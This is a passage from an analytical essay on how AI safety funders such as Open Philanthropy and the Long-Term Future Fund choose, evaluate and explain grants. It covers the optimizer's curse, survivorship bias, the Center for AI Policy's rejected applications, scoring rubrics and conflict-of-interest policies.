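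Open Philanthropy's early reviews are consistent with this. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where the giving was most mature and aimed at near-term results. A year later, his *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* named the same two causes and reported that staff were gaining clarity about how such grants had performed but did not yet have a robust, repeatable process for investigating impact. Neither review claimed similar signs of impact for AI.

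Hits-based giving has not stopped Open Philanthropy from moving away from a whole portfolio in a field where results are easier to see. According to *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, it spun out its criminal justice program as a separate organization in 2021, with $50 million to start, because it had come to think that global health work was significantly more cost-effective. The same comparison seems hard to make for AI safety, since there is no agreed estimate of what those grants have achieved.

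### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

A funder can also go wrong before any grant has had time to fail, by choosing the proposals that look best. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased, because estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to be chosen.

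The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With a hundred worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5. Reading more proposals helps a funder find better ones, but it also gives the funder more chances to badly overestimate its favorite.

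Karnofsky had made a closely related argument five years before his essay on hits. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to whatever comes out on top. He wanted them to combine each estimate with a "prior," meaning what they would have expected of such a project before they saw the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best guess is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is:

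adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10 with an error of 3. Squaring the standard deviation and the error gives variances of 1 and 9, so the adjusted value is (0 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1. With an error of 1, the same estimate would shrink to 5, and with an error of 10, to about 0.1.

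One consequence is that an extravagant claim can deserve less weight than a modest one, because the error in a rough estimate tends to grow with the estimate. Karnofsky was responding partly to people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, since any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost. He thought skeptical inquiry was most necessary when people valued one option far above the rest on little information. He also worried about accountability, because if donors simply follow the highest estimate, a charity gains nothing by disclosing details that might lower its own.

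This does not make Karnofsky's 2016 essay a reversal. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that a donor can aim for the highest expected value and still correct the estimates, and Karnofsky already preferred informed intuition to formulas that were too rough. But intuitions also contain errors. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds the same uncertainty, potential for bias and "optimization-like process" in an informal comparison of charities. A grantmaker who funds whatever seems most exciting will tend to fund projects they have overrated, whether or not they use formulas.

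Ord's other comment is more helpful to hits-based giving. He accepted a normal or log-normal distribution as a fair approximation in many cases, but not in extreme ones such as hits. Suppose that 99% of projects are worth nothing and 1% are worth 10. This prior has nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the one above, but an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 now shrinks only to about 7. The estimate shrinks less because the normal distribution made a project worth 10 practically impossible, and this prior does not. Karnofsky replied that most of his arguments did not depend on the normal distribution. His reply has some merit, because if the error rises from 3 to 5, even this prior cuts the estimate to about 0.7.

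A funder can do well by picking the most promising long shots if big hits exist and its estimates are fairly accurate. To check either condition, it would need to know how earlier grants turned out.

### The failures missing from history

Funders who cannot learn enough from their own grants can study other people's, as Karnofsky did when he cited the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. This approach may introduce survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded.

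*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, by the management scholar Denrell, describes the general problem. People who study organizations mostly see the survivors, and among survivors a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it has no such effect across all organizations. As Stanford GSB (2004) explained, risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, and data on the ones that end badly tends to disappear.

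The same thing could easily happen in philanthropy. Suppose a hundred cautious donors each achieve one unit of good, while among a hundred bold donors, 95 achieve nothing and five achieve twenty units each. Both groups average one unit per donor. But a book about the greatest gifts of the century would include five bold donors and no cautious ones, and a reader might well conclude that bold giving does more good on average.

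Karnofsky answers that each issue had only a short list of prominent donors. That limits the pool for any one issue, but he chose the issues afterward, knowing where the hits had been. If there were fifty issues with five prominent donors each, the whole pool was 250 donors.

His better defense is the size of the hits. He cited a claim that the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation, and if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves even a small part of the credit, that one success could outweigh thousands of failed grants. This is good evidence that enormous hits are possible, but much weaker evidence about how often a funder should expect one, because history could contain a Green Revolution whether one such grant in a hundred succeeds or one in a hundred thousand.

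Another limitation of the examples, which Open Philanthropy disclosed in a parenthesis, is that Karnofsky chose them for the size of their impact, whether positive or negative. One is the long campaign by conservative donors to change the American legal profession, which readers will judge good or bad depending on their politics. Any estimate of the returns to bold philanthropy would have to subtract the large harms.

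A fair test would start with a list of funders chosen without regard to their results. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by their total spending. If the result per dollar was about as good as that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, he would be "pretty convinced" by hits-based giving. He offered $1,500 for the work, and later $2,000.

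The plan grew into a blind comparison. A researcher would pick five large foreign-aid funders that leaned toward hits and five that leaned toward evidence, then describe four grants from each. Hurford and a colleague would rank the forty grants without knowing who had made them. In August 2017, however, Hurford reported that studying the ten biggest foundations was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. The general case for hits-based giving therefore remains largely untested, partly because foundations don't have to keep the public records needed to test it.

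### When a funder gets only one try

Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that funders of AI governance, meaning work on the laws and institutions that control AI, are in an especially bad position to learn. He was not a neutral observer, because he had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that stopped operating that year after the main AI safety funders declined to support it. But his argument does not depend on whether they were right to decline.

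He started from how an inexperienced funder could become a good one by trial and error. If it pays for malaria programs, it can track malaria rates among the people those programs serve and see which programs worked. After enough rounds, it can also see which of its staff picked the good programs and what methods they used.

Green-Lowe thought this process can hardly begin in AI governance. By the time a funder knows whether a catastrophe will happen, it may be too late to make different grants. He imagined a funder who feels confident about a research paper on AI policy and later wants to know if that confidence was justified. The funder can check whether the paper came out, whether other researchers liked it and how often they cited it, but Green-Lowe thought none of these was closely related to whether the paper had made the world safer. A grantmaker could therefore spend years in the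 job, working hard and thinking carefully, without getting much better at it.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people usually deal with risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and then improving their defenses. This does not work for threats to humanity's whole future, which leave "no opportunity to learn from failure." Bostrom concluded that humanity has to anticipate such dangers and get its precautions sufficiently right the first time, and funders of AI safety often reason this way. But Bostrom added that few institutions can do this consistently, and that attempts to do it can easily backfire. The lack of second chances is therefore as good a reason to doubt that the people acting have got it right as it is to act early.

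Green-Lowe's argument is strongest about the final, all-or-nothing outcome. Before then, legislatures pass or reject bills, companies keep or break their safety commitments, and AI systems cause smaller incidents that people can learn from, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. He accepted that a funder could get useful data by carefully choosing reasonable proxies for success and making a special effort to measure them, but he complained that AI safety funders did not appear to have done so. This is a criticism of their practice, which they could improve.

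### What milestones can add

Funders reply that they can learn from a grant before its final outcome is known. Davis distinguished a grant's impact from "updates," developments that raise or lower the funder's expectations. When Open Philanthropy backed a campaign to influence the Federal Reserve, the campaigners built partnerships in all twelve cities with a regional Fed bank and met ten of the twelve regional presidents. Another grantee, a panel on biological threats, published 33 recommendations, and the head of the CIA cited its report. Open Philanthropy renewed both grants. Staff seeking a renewal also had to score their original predictions, so the process could also reveal disappointing results. Many technical AI safety projects now have similarly clear goals, as Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours.

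A grantee can meet every milestone, though, and still be following a mistaken theory of how the work will reduce risk. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of meeting its milestones and a 20% chance that the theory behind it is right. It will be a hit only if it meets the milestones and the theory is right, so its chance of being a hit is 10%. Once the grantee meets the milestones, that chance rises to 20%, which is a good reason to renew the grant. But meeting further milestones of the same kind leaves the chance at 20%, because it shows that the team is competent without providing evidence about the theory.

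Shared theories also undermine the portfolio arithmetic, which treated grants as unrelated bets. If twenty such projects all depend on the same theory, the chance that all of them miss is 80%, compared with 12% if their outcomes were independent, although the expected number of hits is two in both cases. A funder with twenty grants may in effect have made only one bet, and its record will then contain much less information than the number of grants suggests. This is a serious possibility in AI safety, where many projects share assumptions about how advanced AI will work and who will control it.

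Milestones can also measure the opinions of people who already accept the theory. *Feedback from where?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that many of that community's feedback loops track members' beliefs and decisions instead of results in the world. Its examples were weak. A reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours explained that the organization investigates what its most influential advisees achieve and does not just count advising calls. The post's author later regretted parts of the presentation but stood by the basic point, which does apply to some common signs of success in AI safety. If safety researchers cite a paper, a safety organization hires its author and a second safety funder supports the next project, the people making these favorable judgments may all share the same mistake.

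The most useful milestones are ones that a grantee would probably miss if the theory were wrong. For example, a method for detecting deception in AI models can publicly fail a test. Publication is a weaker milestone for a policy paper, which will usually get published whether or not anyone in government needs it. If the grantee says in advance which officials it expects to change a draft rule because of the paper, and by when, the funder can find out within a year or two that part of the theory was false.

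## The objection that grants are decided without written criteria

Milestones can guide a grantee as well as a funder, but only if the funder announces them in time. Green-Lowe complained in June 2025 that he had built up the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) without ever learning what funders wanted it to achieve, such as how many bills they expected it to change for $2 million or how many meetings they expected it to hold with congressional offices. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned the work down as impossible on that budget, or refocused it and met the target.

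His larger objection was that the main AI safety funders decide most governance grants by informal judgment, without a written standard that applicants or funders could use to check a decision.

Green-Lowe had lost his organization, had publicly asked for donations a month earlier, and was arguing that funders spend too much on research and too little on advocacy like his. But he sent the five largest institutional funders an advance copy. Several offered corrections, and by his account none changed his main point. He also published some of the rejection letters, so readers don't have to rely on his summary of them.

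### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, including mandatory audits of the most advanced systems. Its first team was four volunteers with no political experience, and it said early on that its initial money came from private donors and a program called Lightspeed Grants. By May 2025, Green-Lowe had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 mainstream media appearances. Three congressional offices had accepted edits to their draft bills that he thought would significantly improve safety, but none of the three bills passed. CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year to pay its team of ten.

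Raising money had been easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising that person's salary for the year took about one hour. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several smaller donors all declined to help. He concluded that CAIP's reputation among funders had quietly plummeted. The informality he later objected to had helped him in 2024, since a donor who scored applications against written criteria would probably have needed more than half an hour.

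Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. Its staff thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas, but they concluded that its counterfactual impact (the difference a grant would make) did not meet their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy organizations. These nonprofits can lobby much more freely than ordinary charities, but donations to them are not tax-deductible, so their funding is scarce. Staff also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes." They found its lobbying record better than they had first thought but still not strong enough.

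CAIP could at least learn from this that the funder preferred its ideas to its lobbying. But Green-Lowe could not tell what standard CAIP had to meet or how far short it had fallen. Open Philanthropy had called CAIP's strengths and weaknesses an "imperfect match" for its activities, and he asked whether that meant two out of five or four out of five. He also asked how staff had compared an advocacy group with the researchers they were funding.

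Longview said in a shorter letter that it thought CAIP was doing good work, but that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. Longview promises donors quantitative predictions about the grants it recommends, so Green-Lowe asked whether it had made any for CAIP and, if not, how it knew the other opportunities were better.

The Long-Term Future Fund sent CAIP a form rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Green-Lowe then approached the fund's managers individually. His email to the head of the fund went to spam. Another manager did not know enough about CAIP to have a strong view, and a third, who had worked at CAIP, repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. A fourth worried that CAIP was conflating catastrophic risks with the ordinary unreliability of AI systems. Green-Lowe cited three articles in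 which CAIP had been open about catastrophic risk, but the manager did not directly respond to them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund passes on anonymous comments from its recommenders, the people who advise on its grants, and allows one round of follow-up questions. One recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Another said there were more excellent policy organizations than there was money to fund. Some thought other groups had achieved more policy changes but did not name the changes. Macroscopic Ventures wrote only that it had consulted some advisors and decided against a grant.

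Funders could have written any of these replies after a careful investigation or a careless one, and CAIP had no way of telling which.

The letters do not show that the funders were wrong to decline. One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues later conceded that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members amid disagreements about its direction. The colleague also admitted that nobody really knows how much difference CAIP made. Several people familiar with the funders told this colleague that CAIP's shortcomings were the main reason it had trouble raising money. If they were right, Green-Lowe, as a new director, badly needed to hear specific criticisms, but he heard very few of them while he could still act on them.

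### The criteria and scores that already existed

Open Philanthropy did publish criteria. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance work, staff listed six main considerations:

- **Theory of change:** whether the applicant has a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk.
- **Track record:** whether the applicant has managed similar projects well or shows promise of doing so.
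- **Strategic judgment:** whether the applicant makes well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty or time pressure.
- **Project risks:** whether the applicant knows the main ways the project could fail or do harm.
- **Cost-effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable for the planned activities.
- **Scale:** whether the grant is a suitable size, which for a first grant usually meant $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

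Staff weighed these "holistically" and focused on the first three when reading the short initial applications. They did not plan to give feedback on most of those applications.

CAIP could tell from the list, for example, that its budget was within the usual range. But applicants could not tell how much each item counted or what would be good enough. Green-Lowe thought the letter to CAIP might reflect three of the six considerations, and he found no discussion of the others.

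Some of the difficulty comes from disagreement inside the funder. Shortly after the 2024 election, the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, told critics that even the AI staff often disagreed about which grants were above the bar and had never settled these questions by majority vote. He also said that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy" and that his team regularly recommended right-of-center work to other donors. A reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant. The six criteria did not mention this restriction, which someone planning to start a conservative advocacy group would want to know about before hiring anyone.

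The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications without a fixed set of factors. One manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier periods. Managers took care over the exact number only when an application was close to the threshold. They were mostly judging how likely the application was to pass, and did not explicitly estimate its cost-effectiveness.

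Green-Lowe considered this only a small step in the right direction, because a manager who undervalues advocacy will give it a low score. A single overall score doesn't show whether the manager doubted the team, the plan or lobbying in general.

### Points, judges and written exceptions

Green-Lowe took his remedy from his previous career. He had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. The funder first announced a goal, a budget and a timetable, then published the factors it would score and how applicants could earn points for each. A program that moved people into housing could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes.

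When HomeBase could not count something, it described in detail what it was looking for, and a panel of independent judges rated how fully each applicant had achieved it. HomeBase averaged the ratings, ranked the applications by total score and published the scores. Federal law required this process, but Green-Lowe reported that churches, hospitals and private foundations regarded it as normal.

He did not want AI safety funders to treat the totals as binding. A grantmaker who still thinks the points are misleading after adding them up should write down why and then ignore them. If a fund values having managers with different views, each manager could publish their own criteria.

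He also estimated what rubrics would cost. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and he put the average foundation's overhead at 11% to 15%. Spending a twentieth of that overhead on designing and explaining rubrics would take about half a percent of the money granted, or roughly $600,000 a year, enough for a couple of full-time employees. The estimate leaves out the time grantmakers would spend scoring applications and applicants would spend documenting their claims. But the objection that a funder cannot afford a rubric gets weaker as budgets grow. Half a percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year would be $5 million.

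A funder could use a rubric to compare advocacy grants. Suppose it can support only one of two groups. Over the past year, the first group held 100 meetings with staff of the committees that handle AI bills, and congressional offices accepted three of its edits. The second held 200 meetings and got one edit accepted. The funder awards ten points for each accepted edit, up to 40, and one point for every ten meetings, up to 20. Three judges each give up to 40 points for each group's plan.

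| Factor | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits | 30 | 10 |
| Meetings | 10 | 20 |
| Plan (average of three judges) | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 60 |

The first group wins. A grantmaker who believes that the second group's one edit matters more than the other three combined could still recommend that group, but would have to put that belief in writing. Colleagues could then challenge it, and the funder could later check whether it held up.

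But the ranking depends heavily on the weights. This funder treats one accepted edit as worth 100 meetings. If it instead gave five points per edit and two points for every ten meetings, and raised the limit for meetings to 40 points, an edit would be worth only 25 meetings, and the second group would win by 75 to 62. No one has good evidence that an edit is worth 100 meetings or that it is worth 25.

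Counting beds makes sense for a funder of homelessness services, even if the exact weights are debatable, because a bed for someone who would otherwise sleep outside is already much of what the funder wants to buy. A meeting with a congressional aide is valuable only if it helps to change a law, and the law only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. A funder that scores meetings has to guess how likely both are, and a precise total can make those guesses look more solid than they are.

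Still, once a funder writes down a guess, other people can argue with it. Green-Lowe's example was Ability Central, a funder that gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for a clear assessment of why a project is needed. He thought that was a mistake, and he could say so because Ability Central had published its weights. Critics who suspect that Open Philanthropy undervalues advocacy have no published weights to dispute, so they have to infer its preferences from its grants.

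A points system also fits hits-based giving rather badly. Expected value is the chance of success multiplied by the benefit, but a rubric adds points together, so a competent group can score well with a plan that would achieve almost nothing even if it worked. Averaging the judges' ratings also brings back the problem that a proposal nobody dislikes can beat one that two experts love. A funder could reduce both problems by setting a minimum score for importance and letting one enthusiastic judge trigger a closer look. Green-Lowe's written exceptions would help too, although in a portfolio of long shots the exceptions might outnumber the ordinary cases.

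### Would applicants game the targets?

One grantmaker defended the lack of explicit targets by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people try to score well on it. If funders count meetings, advocates may arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior aides. In the example above, a group could earn its full 20 points that way unless somebody checked whom it had met.

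Green-Lowe replied that the funder could add a factor for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the rubric reasonably approximated what the funder wanted. Restaurants know what food inspectors will check, but the checklist is still useful because the easiest way to appear to have washed the dishes is to wash them. He accepted that a one-page checklist wouldn't be enough for a billion-dollar grant. For a million-dollar grant with a five-page rubric, he thought cheating would usually be more trouble than it was worth.

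The comparison works when faking a result is about as hard as achieving it. Accepted edits meet this condition better than meetings do, because a congressional office has to agree to them. But Green-Lowe would not publicly name the three offices that had accepted CAIP's edits, because doing so would have seriously breached Washington norms, so outsiders could not have checked the most impressive item on CAIP's list. Adding a factor for quality would require the same kind of judgment that the rubric was supposed to constrain.

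Keeping the criteria vague does not stop applicants from gaming them. Applicants who don't know what a funder wants will still try to impress it, and those who know the staff can make better guesses. One Long-Term Future Fund manager told Green-Lowe that his thoughts on grantmaking were spread across many forum comments and would be "kind of a pain to stitch together." Publishing them on one page would have given everyone the same information, instead of favoring people with the time or connections to piece them together.

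The same manager doubted that any functional fund had formalized grantmaking criteria. Many government programs and foundations score applications, so this is wrong unless "functional" excludes them. Green-Lowe pointed to several foundations' rubrics. He showed that rubrics are common, but did not compare the results of funders who use them with those of funders who don't. Formal criteria could still harm speculative research even if they work well enough for homeless shelters.

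Another manager at the fund had made a more careful case years earlier. He said he would not score applicants on a simple rubric, just as a venture capitalist would not score startups that way. He intended to judge whether each plan would work, based on his own understanding of what mattered. He admitted that applicants would find his decisions harder to predict, but he expected less gaming and less chasing of prestige. He also thought he would learn more, because he could check whether his concrete predictions about each project came true. To do that he would have to record the predictions, and that record would already contain most of an explanation for the applicant.

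### Counting dooms per dollar

A funder cannot use points for meetings and edits to choose between supporting a lobbyist and supporting a laboratory. One Long-Term Future Fund manager had suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could compare all AI safety projects by the number of "microdooms" they avert per dollar. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a project that lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 of them. A year of CAIP's work, at $1.6 million, would cost $16,000 per microdoom if it averted 100 and $1.6 million if it averted only one.

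*Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* shows how much estimates of impact depend on their starting assumptions. Its simplest model assumes that increasing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. Dividing by the 9,650 extra people gives about ten microdooms for each additional career. If the larger field would lower the risk by only one percentage point, the result falls to about one. Another of its models gives 31 microdooms for the median professional and 269 for someone at the 90th percentile. Nobody could tell which of these figures was right by watching CAIP at work.

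Grantmakers who use microdooms can also disagree about how long the danger will last. A microdoom is a share of the total risk. Two grantmakers may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next ten years, but if one of them expects the danger to continue for centuries, that grantmaker will estimate a smaller effect on the total.

When Green-Lowe followed up in 2025, the manager who had suggested the measure no longer favored it. He had come to think that cost-effectiveness estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgment. He believed this was the standard view among grantmakers. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* similarly says that evaluators usually rely on expert intuition and an unstated bar, and that they lack the means to move away from individual judgment soon.

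Green-Lowe thought that even a poor estimate would probably be more accurate than a judgment made without numbers, if the grantmaker was honest about the margin of error. This is plausible for large differences. If one grantmaker thinks a project averts 100 microdooms and another thinks it averts one, they have found a disagreement worth discussing. It is much less plausible that the estimates could rank two respectable policy groups.

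Green-Lowe then argued that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's value even to the nearest power of ten, they shouldn't choose among projects at all. He said they should instead fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy. But a funder can't decide whether advocacy or research is more effective without some estimate of what each achieves. If such estimates are hopeless for single grants, it is hard to see why he should be so confident about whole categories.

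### Criteria, scores and reasons

Green-Lowe asks for criteria before a grant, scores during the decision and reasons afterward. A funder could reasonably adopt some of these without the others.

Funders have good reason to announce their criteria in advance, even if they do not score applications with points. A funder could tell an advocacy group that it will consider renewing a grant only if at least two senior congressional offices have adopted the group's edits within 18 months. The group could then decide whether to accept the money and whom to hire. The funder might still be wrong about the value of the edits, but the group would know the standard before it spent the budget.

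Since Green-Lowe wrote, the organization has been renamed Coefficient Giving but has not moved far in this direction. Its *Request for Proposals* keeps the same six considerations, the same holistic approach and the same policy of not giving feedback on most initial applications. Coefficient Giving closed the call on January 25, 2026, because it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps in the field and filling them. That may well lead to better grants, since staff can look for work that nobody has proposed. But it also leaves groups that staff have not noticed with less guidance about what to propose, at least until another call opens.

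Separate scores for each factor would matter more to the funder than to applicants. If staff had some way of recognizing success, they could check after a few years whether, for example, applicants who scored high on strategic judgment had done better. They could not learn this from the Long-Term Future Fund's single overall number.

Giving reasons afterward takes a lot of time when most applicants are unsuccessful. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263. Even half an hour of feedback for each of the other 615 would have taken more than 300 hours, and many of the fund's managers were part-time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* describes a less time-consuming process. Applicants first send a short pre-proposal. Before deciding, the foundation shares reviewers' comments with the most promising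 applicants, who can reply, revise their proposals and have the reviewers look again. Under this kind of process, Green-Lowe could have answered the worry about CAIP's message while the answer might still have affected the decision.

Other funders publish reasons for their grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* includes the reasoning behind all 331 grants in its regranting program, in which individual experts have given away $5.1 million. Founders Pledge explains individual AI governance grants, such as $63,000 for a public dashboard of AI test results, in a few sentences. Donors and critics can use these explanations, but a rejected applicant learns little from reading why somebody else succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* was more useful to rejected applicants because it described grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, with the details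 fictionalized to protect the applicants.

That fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing team explained in 2026 that it would not pass the name to new managers because the fund's record was mostly "a reflection of particular people's judgement." This shows a practical drawback of relying on unwritten judgment, which is lost when the people leave. EA Funds describes the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as hits-based. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, with breakdowns of its grants and representative write-ups of what it funded and why. It has asked the public to judge it by those reports. It also promises applicants quick and reliable responses, but has not committed to telling unsuccessful applicants why it rejected them.

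## The objection that trusted insiders are favored

Critics expect a hits-based funder to favor people its staff already know, because it asks for less evidence than other funders and relies more on trust. An applicant who never learns why they were rejected may suspect that the successful applicants knew someone at the funder, and in AI safety many of them probably did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many of its staff are actively involved in organizations and communities that benefit from its grants, or have close personal ties to them.

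### How a network can end up funding itself

A funder can come to favor insiders without anyone acting dishonestly. It hires a specialist partly because the specialist knows the leading people in a field. The specialist funds people they trust and asks those people about everyone else. After a few years, some of the grantees are advising the funder, vouching for new applicants or making grants themselves. Most of them know each other, and an applicant from outside the group has nobody to vouch for them, even with an equally good plan.

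Suppose 100 people apply with equally good plans, and the staff know half of them. If the staff fund 40% of the people they know and 20% of the strangers, they will fund 20 people they know and 10 strangers, so two-thirds of the grantees will come from the staff's own circle. If the funder later chooses its advisers from its grantees, about two-thirds of the advisers will come from that circle too.

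Even a careful check on an unknown applicant can depend on whom insiders know. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linchuan Zhang (Linch, 2023), who evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, described an applicant who wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from an academic perspective that hardly anyone in the field represents. Zhang asked around until he found an acquaintance in that general area whom his colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance didn't know the subfield but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigor by the usual standards, and the fund rejected the application. The check was sensible and the decision may well have been right, but it relied on the opinion of someone the fund's staff happened to know.

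Early funders had little choice. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain that the movement began before universities offered courses or credentials in AI safety, so funders had to back people who had no proven success in the field. Knowing someone personally took the place of a diploma. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture." They attribute this partly to the rationalists, a community devoted to clear thinking that grew up around the blog LessWrong. (Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies and depends on the same small group of donors.)

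### Favoritism, shared beliefs and expertise

If a funder accepts insiders twice as often as strangers, its staff may be favoring friends. They may instead be backing people who share their beliefs about AI, whom they meet at the same events. Some insiders may also be better applicants, since the people who know most about a small field have usually worked together.

It is easiest to tell whether a funder's staff favor their friends or people who share their beliefs in cases where friendship and belief conflict. If the staff fund strangers who agree with them but turn down friends who don't, they are choosing by belief. This would clear them of favoritism but not of funding only one set of views, and an applicant who rejects the funder's whole theory would be no better off.

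A researcher could test for favoritism by comparing insiders' and outsiders' projects that only just won funding. If the staff hold outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' borderline projects should do better. For example, 30% of them might reach their goals, compared with 10% of the insiders'. If the two rates are about equal, the staff were probably using their connections to judge quality, and judging it fairly well. Average results across all grants can mislead, because insiders could have more of the best projects and still get lenient treatment at the margin. The judges of the results would also have to include people who don't share the funder's beliefs, or they would be counting agreement as success.

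Hiding applicants' names from reviewers is simpler but less conclusive. It stops reviewers from helping their friends, but it also stops them from using what they know about who finishes projects on time. If insiders did worse under blind review, either change could explain it.

Coefficient Giving already has the records for another test, because its grant investigators forecast how grants will turn out and keep lists of their relationships. If investigators with close ties to a grantee are overoptimistic more often than their colleagues, friendship is distorting their judgment, but if their forecasts are more accurate, the ties are helping. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison.

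No one appears to have published a statistical analysis of the network of AI safety funders and grantees, though researchers have done this for science philanthropy in general. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) used tax forms from 685,397 American nonprofits to identify nearly a million grants to institutions involved in science and higher education. The researchers mapped which funders supported which recipients and found that these links helped to predict future support. They also found that philanthropists tend to give locally, which suggests that research excellence is not their only criterion.

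The same method could show how much AI safety grants depend on earlier ones, but not why. A funder might keep going back to the same people out of loyalty, because they share its views, or because it judged them correctly. Tax forms also leave out friendships, marriages and shared houses.

### What the funder discloses

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing staff members' relationships with grantees and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization's thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few disclosures that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. For example, the write-up of the 2017 grant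 to OpenAI still describes family and household ties.

The decision removed a means of checking the funder. That same month, an outsider posting as riceissa (2017) compiled a table of Open Philanthropy's grants, listing each one's recipient, amount, date and cause, and whether the write-up had disclosed a relationship. Someone could later have used such a table to check whether the grants with disclosed ties were larger, were renewed more often or achieved less. Nobody outside the organization can extend the table to the much larger sums granted afterward.

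The privacy argument has some force. A grantee's romantic partner has not asked to appear on a foundation's website, and the threat of publicity might tempt staff to hide a relationship from their managers. But a funder could still report each year, without naming anyone, how many grants involved a close friend, a relative or a former employer of the investigator, how much money those grants totaled, and what the funder did about the conflicts.

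The organization's rules now look stricter than the approach Karnofsky described in 2016, when he preferred disclosure to recusal. Each investigator must list family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that may overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists and, in consultation with leadership, recommends what to do. It can recommend telling the other people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the investigator withdraw. The recommendation depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and in a small field there may often not be one.

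Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards and requires them to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't decline. Failing to disclose a conflict can count against an employee's performance. An earlier summary from Open Philanthropy gave blunter examples of conflicts, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or one who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

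These are serious rules, and critics who assume that staff can quietly pay their friends are ignoring them. But the public summary doesn't say how often investigators have conflicts or have to withdraw, so outsiders have to trust that the policy is enforced.

### Concentration of money and careers

Insiders' advantages matter more when one funder dominates, because outsiders it turns down have fewer other funders to approach. Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, the field's main grantmaker and report that it had given the field $330 million by 2023. In 2025 it supplied about 70% of AI safety philanthropy.

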